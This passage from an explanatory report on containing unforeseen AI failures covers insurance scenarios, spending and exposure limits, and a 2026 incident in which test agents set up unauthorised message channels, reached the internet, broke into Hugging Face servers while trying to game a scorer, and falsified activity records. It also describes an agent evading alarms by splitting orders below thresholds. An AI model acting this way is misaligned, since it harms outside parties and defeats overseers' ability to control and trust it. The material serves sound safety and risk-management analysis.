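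Carpenter and colleagues propose a national version of this exercise. The US Treasury already runs one for terrorism, as part of the programme under which it shares insurers' losses. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers in this market have to answer. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, had an estimated cost of more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

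The Treasury could ask insurers what would happen if a widely used AI model ordered unwanted stock for two weeks at thousands of companies. To answer, an insurer would have to add up the limits on its clients' policies, including any that cover such losses without mentioning AI (silent cover).

Insurers could use these scenarios to estimate how much a disaster might cost, but not how likely it is. That is still progress, because once an unlisted event has a description and an estimated cost, an insurer can decide how much of the risk to carry. Carpenter and colleagues admit that AI disasters could set one another off and spread much further than most terrorist attacks, but argue that many would end in kinds of damage insurers already know how to estimate, such as a cloud outage. They also point out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in 2001 and now has a thriving insurance market. However,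 a government backs that market, so its success isn't due to scenarios alone.

### Limits that work whatever the cause

The distributor also needs protections that don't depend on listing failures in advance, however long its list becomes. The simplest is to limit how much a new system does at first. If a new version of the model handles 5% of the distributor's orders, or $200,000 a day, and staff find any fault within three days, a fault can affect at most $600,000 of orders.

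| Share of orders given to the new version | Daily limit | Most that a fault can affect in three days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| 25% | $1 million | $3 million |
| 100% | $4 million | $12 million |

This calculation needs no probability, and it works equally well for a misread catalogue, a dishonest supplier or a cause that nobody has imagined. If the new version would save $150,000 a year by halving routine errors, holding it at 5% for two weeks would cost only about $5,500.

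Steps are safer still if the company can undo them. If suppliers accept free cancellations for two days, the distributor can cancel the last $400,000 of the $600,000 when it finds the fault.

The three-day figure is the weak part of the calculation. The payment system can enforce a daily limit even if nobody knows what is wrong with an order, but someone has to notice the fault, and people are slow to notice unfamiliar ones. If it took 30 working days, the new version could place $6 million of bad orders. The distributor can prevent this by also limiting the value of unchecked orders. Once $600,000 of the new version's orders are waiting for a buyer to check them, the payment system would refuse any more. Bad orders could then total no more than $600,000 however slow the buyers are, provided that they recognise a bad order when they check it.

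A spending limit doesn't prevent losses that involve no spending. An agent could send the details of 200,000 customers to an outsider in one message that costs nothing, and the leak couldn't be undone. If an agent stops ordering a vital part, it spends nothing, but the distributor loses sales. Someone could follow the chatbot's advice about a gas valve and get hurt. Each of these losses needs a limit in its own units. For example, if the agent can look up only 50 customers a day, it can leak at most 150 customers' details in three days. If its job doesn't require customer data, that limit should be zero.

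Separation keeps a failure from spreading. The distributor could use different agents for heaters and plumbing, each with its own login and budget, so an attacker who tricked one could not spend the other's money. This wouldn't help against a fault in a model that both agents use.

Spare capacity gives a company time to respond when something fails. Ten days' extra stock of the most important 5% of its goods would cost the distributor $2 million, or $120,000 a year at 6%. That stock would help if the model were suspended, an agent stopped ordering or a supplier's factory flooded. Because the stock is useful in so many cases, the distributor can justify it without knowing how likely any one of them is.

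### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It expected the agents to work separately, in isolated environments without internet access. It left out some of the safeguards that protect its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal system. They found a way onto the internet and, from 11 July, broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained some private data and login credentials.

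OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task, although OpenAI reports that some refused.

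Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security investigation after an outage, then repaired the system and resumed the tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face, whose own monitoring had detected the break-in, cut the agents off |
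| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alarm at OpenAI drew attention to suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face |

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson calling the incident "unprecedented", and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes it as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. But ten months earlier, Mylius had included part of it, unauthorised communication channels, in a list of 18 hazards, though the example was a secret link to an outside service and not hundreds of agents working together. OpenAI's own staff had seen the warning signs in May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know how significant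 those signs were. The scale of the incident was new, but OpenAI did not need to foresee it to stop the tests.

OpenAI blames the incident on its models' tendency to cheat on tests, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and willingness to adopt other agents' goals, as well as on missing safeguards and its own slow response to early warnings. It says its current monitoring software, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the software because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from the incident. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its repairs. It had six days on site and relied for much of the reading on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

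The protections in the previous section would have helped to different degrees.

| Protection | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| No system shared between agents | Agents could not have pooled their discoveries, which METR says let them do things none could have done alone |
| No route to the internet, even through another system | They could not have reached Hugging Face |
| A limit on each agent's computing | Fewer agents would have kept trying impossible tasks, since OpenAI found that those using the most computing drove the incident |
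| A rule to stop after any breach of isolation | The tests would have stopped in May until someone had explained the breach |
| A spending limit, reserve or insurance | None would have prevented the break-in |

OpenAI believed that it already had the most important of these limits, isolation from the internet. But a limit protects against unforeseen causes of failure only if the limit itself holds. The rule to stop is therefore the most useful addition, because it covers the possibility that isolation may fail, and staff can follow it without understanding why. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. After the most serious alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The same rule would disrupt the distributor's work very little, since a half-hour stop delays only about 125 orders.

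### When the system reacts to the plan

An AI system may change its behavior in response to information about a contingency plan, whereas the wind doesn't change when engineers publish the speed at which they will close a bridge. Of the differences between AI and the large projects that these tools come from, this is the hardest to deal with.

The agents in the Hugging Face case acted on a false belief. They had read a public paper about the test, and many already had the answers they needed. But the paper led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had found those answers, so they tried to deceive it. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the agents' activity records. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents found their answers, and the attack could not have improved their scores. A planner who had asked what the agents stood to gain from attacking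 Hugging Face would have concluded that they had no reason to do it.

The distributor should therefore treat limits and alarms differently. If the payment system blocks spending above $200,000 a day, it doesn't matter whether the agent has read about the limit. But if an alarm sounds when orders to one supplier reach $50,000 in a day, an agent that has read about the alarm and has instructions to avoid interruptions might order $49,000 worth of goods from each of several suppliers. The distributor should keep alarm levels out of the agent's instructions and any files it can read. It can also look for orders that bunch just below a limit. If about 40 orders a month normally fall between $9,000 and $10,000, and the number jumps to 120, someone should find out why.

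Managers can unintentionally teach an agent to avoid alarms. If they rewrite its instructions after every alarm and keep the version that sets off the fewest, that version may make fewer mistakes, or it may make mistakes the alarm doesn't catch. Occasionally checking randomly chosen orders would help managers tell which has happened.

Staff, insurers and regulators can't judge a plan that is kept secret from them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the limits and the names of those who may stop the system, but show the alarm levels only to the people who need them. Hazard analysis also has to allow for a system that reacts, as Mylius did by including an agent that wins over its own auditor. Carlucci and colleagues warn that their method for finding gradual decline assumes nobody is deliberately working around the safeguards.

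A fallback can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. Suppose the distributor's agent and its backup each have a 2% chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, both fail in about one year in 2,500. If half of each agent's risk comes from a shared model, both fail in about one year in 100. An AI system that checks another's work has the same problem if both use the same model. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records of the agents it was investigating, although some of those agents ran on that model. Clerks are slower than a second AI system, but they are unlikely to share the first agent's faults.

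A different model may also be unavailable when a company needs it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because records of an attack closely resemble the attack itself. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company instead ran a downloadable model on its own computers, and it advises others to have one tested and ready.

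An insurer could reply that losses caused by intelligent opponents are already insurable. Insurers cover theft by burglars who study locks, fraud by people who read the rules on claims, and theft by employees with legitimate access. They also cover attacks by terrorists, who choose their targets partly by how well defended they are.

An insurer can treat an AI agent that misuses its login much like a dishonest clerk, by requiring a spending limit and a second person's approval, and by capping what the policy pays. This approach suits a single company but is less convincing for a model that thousands of companies use. Dishonest clerks mostly work separately, and a new trick takes time to spread among them. If a model finds a way around a common approval rule at one company, copies of it may do the same at all the others within days.

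Insurers also price theft partly by motive. They charge a jeweller more than a bookshop because they know what thieves want and have long records of what thieves took. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained nothing from it, so an insurer looking for companies with something worth stealing would have had little reason to expect that attack. Terrorism is a closer comparison, since attacks are rare and the motives are harder to factor into a premium. Insurers that cover terrorism limit what they pay, use imagined scenarios in place of a long record, and share the largest losses with a government.
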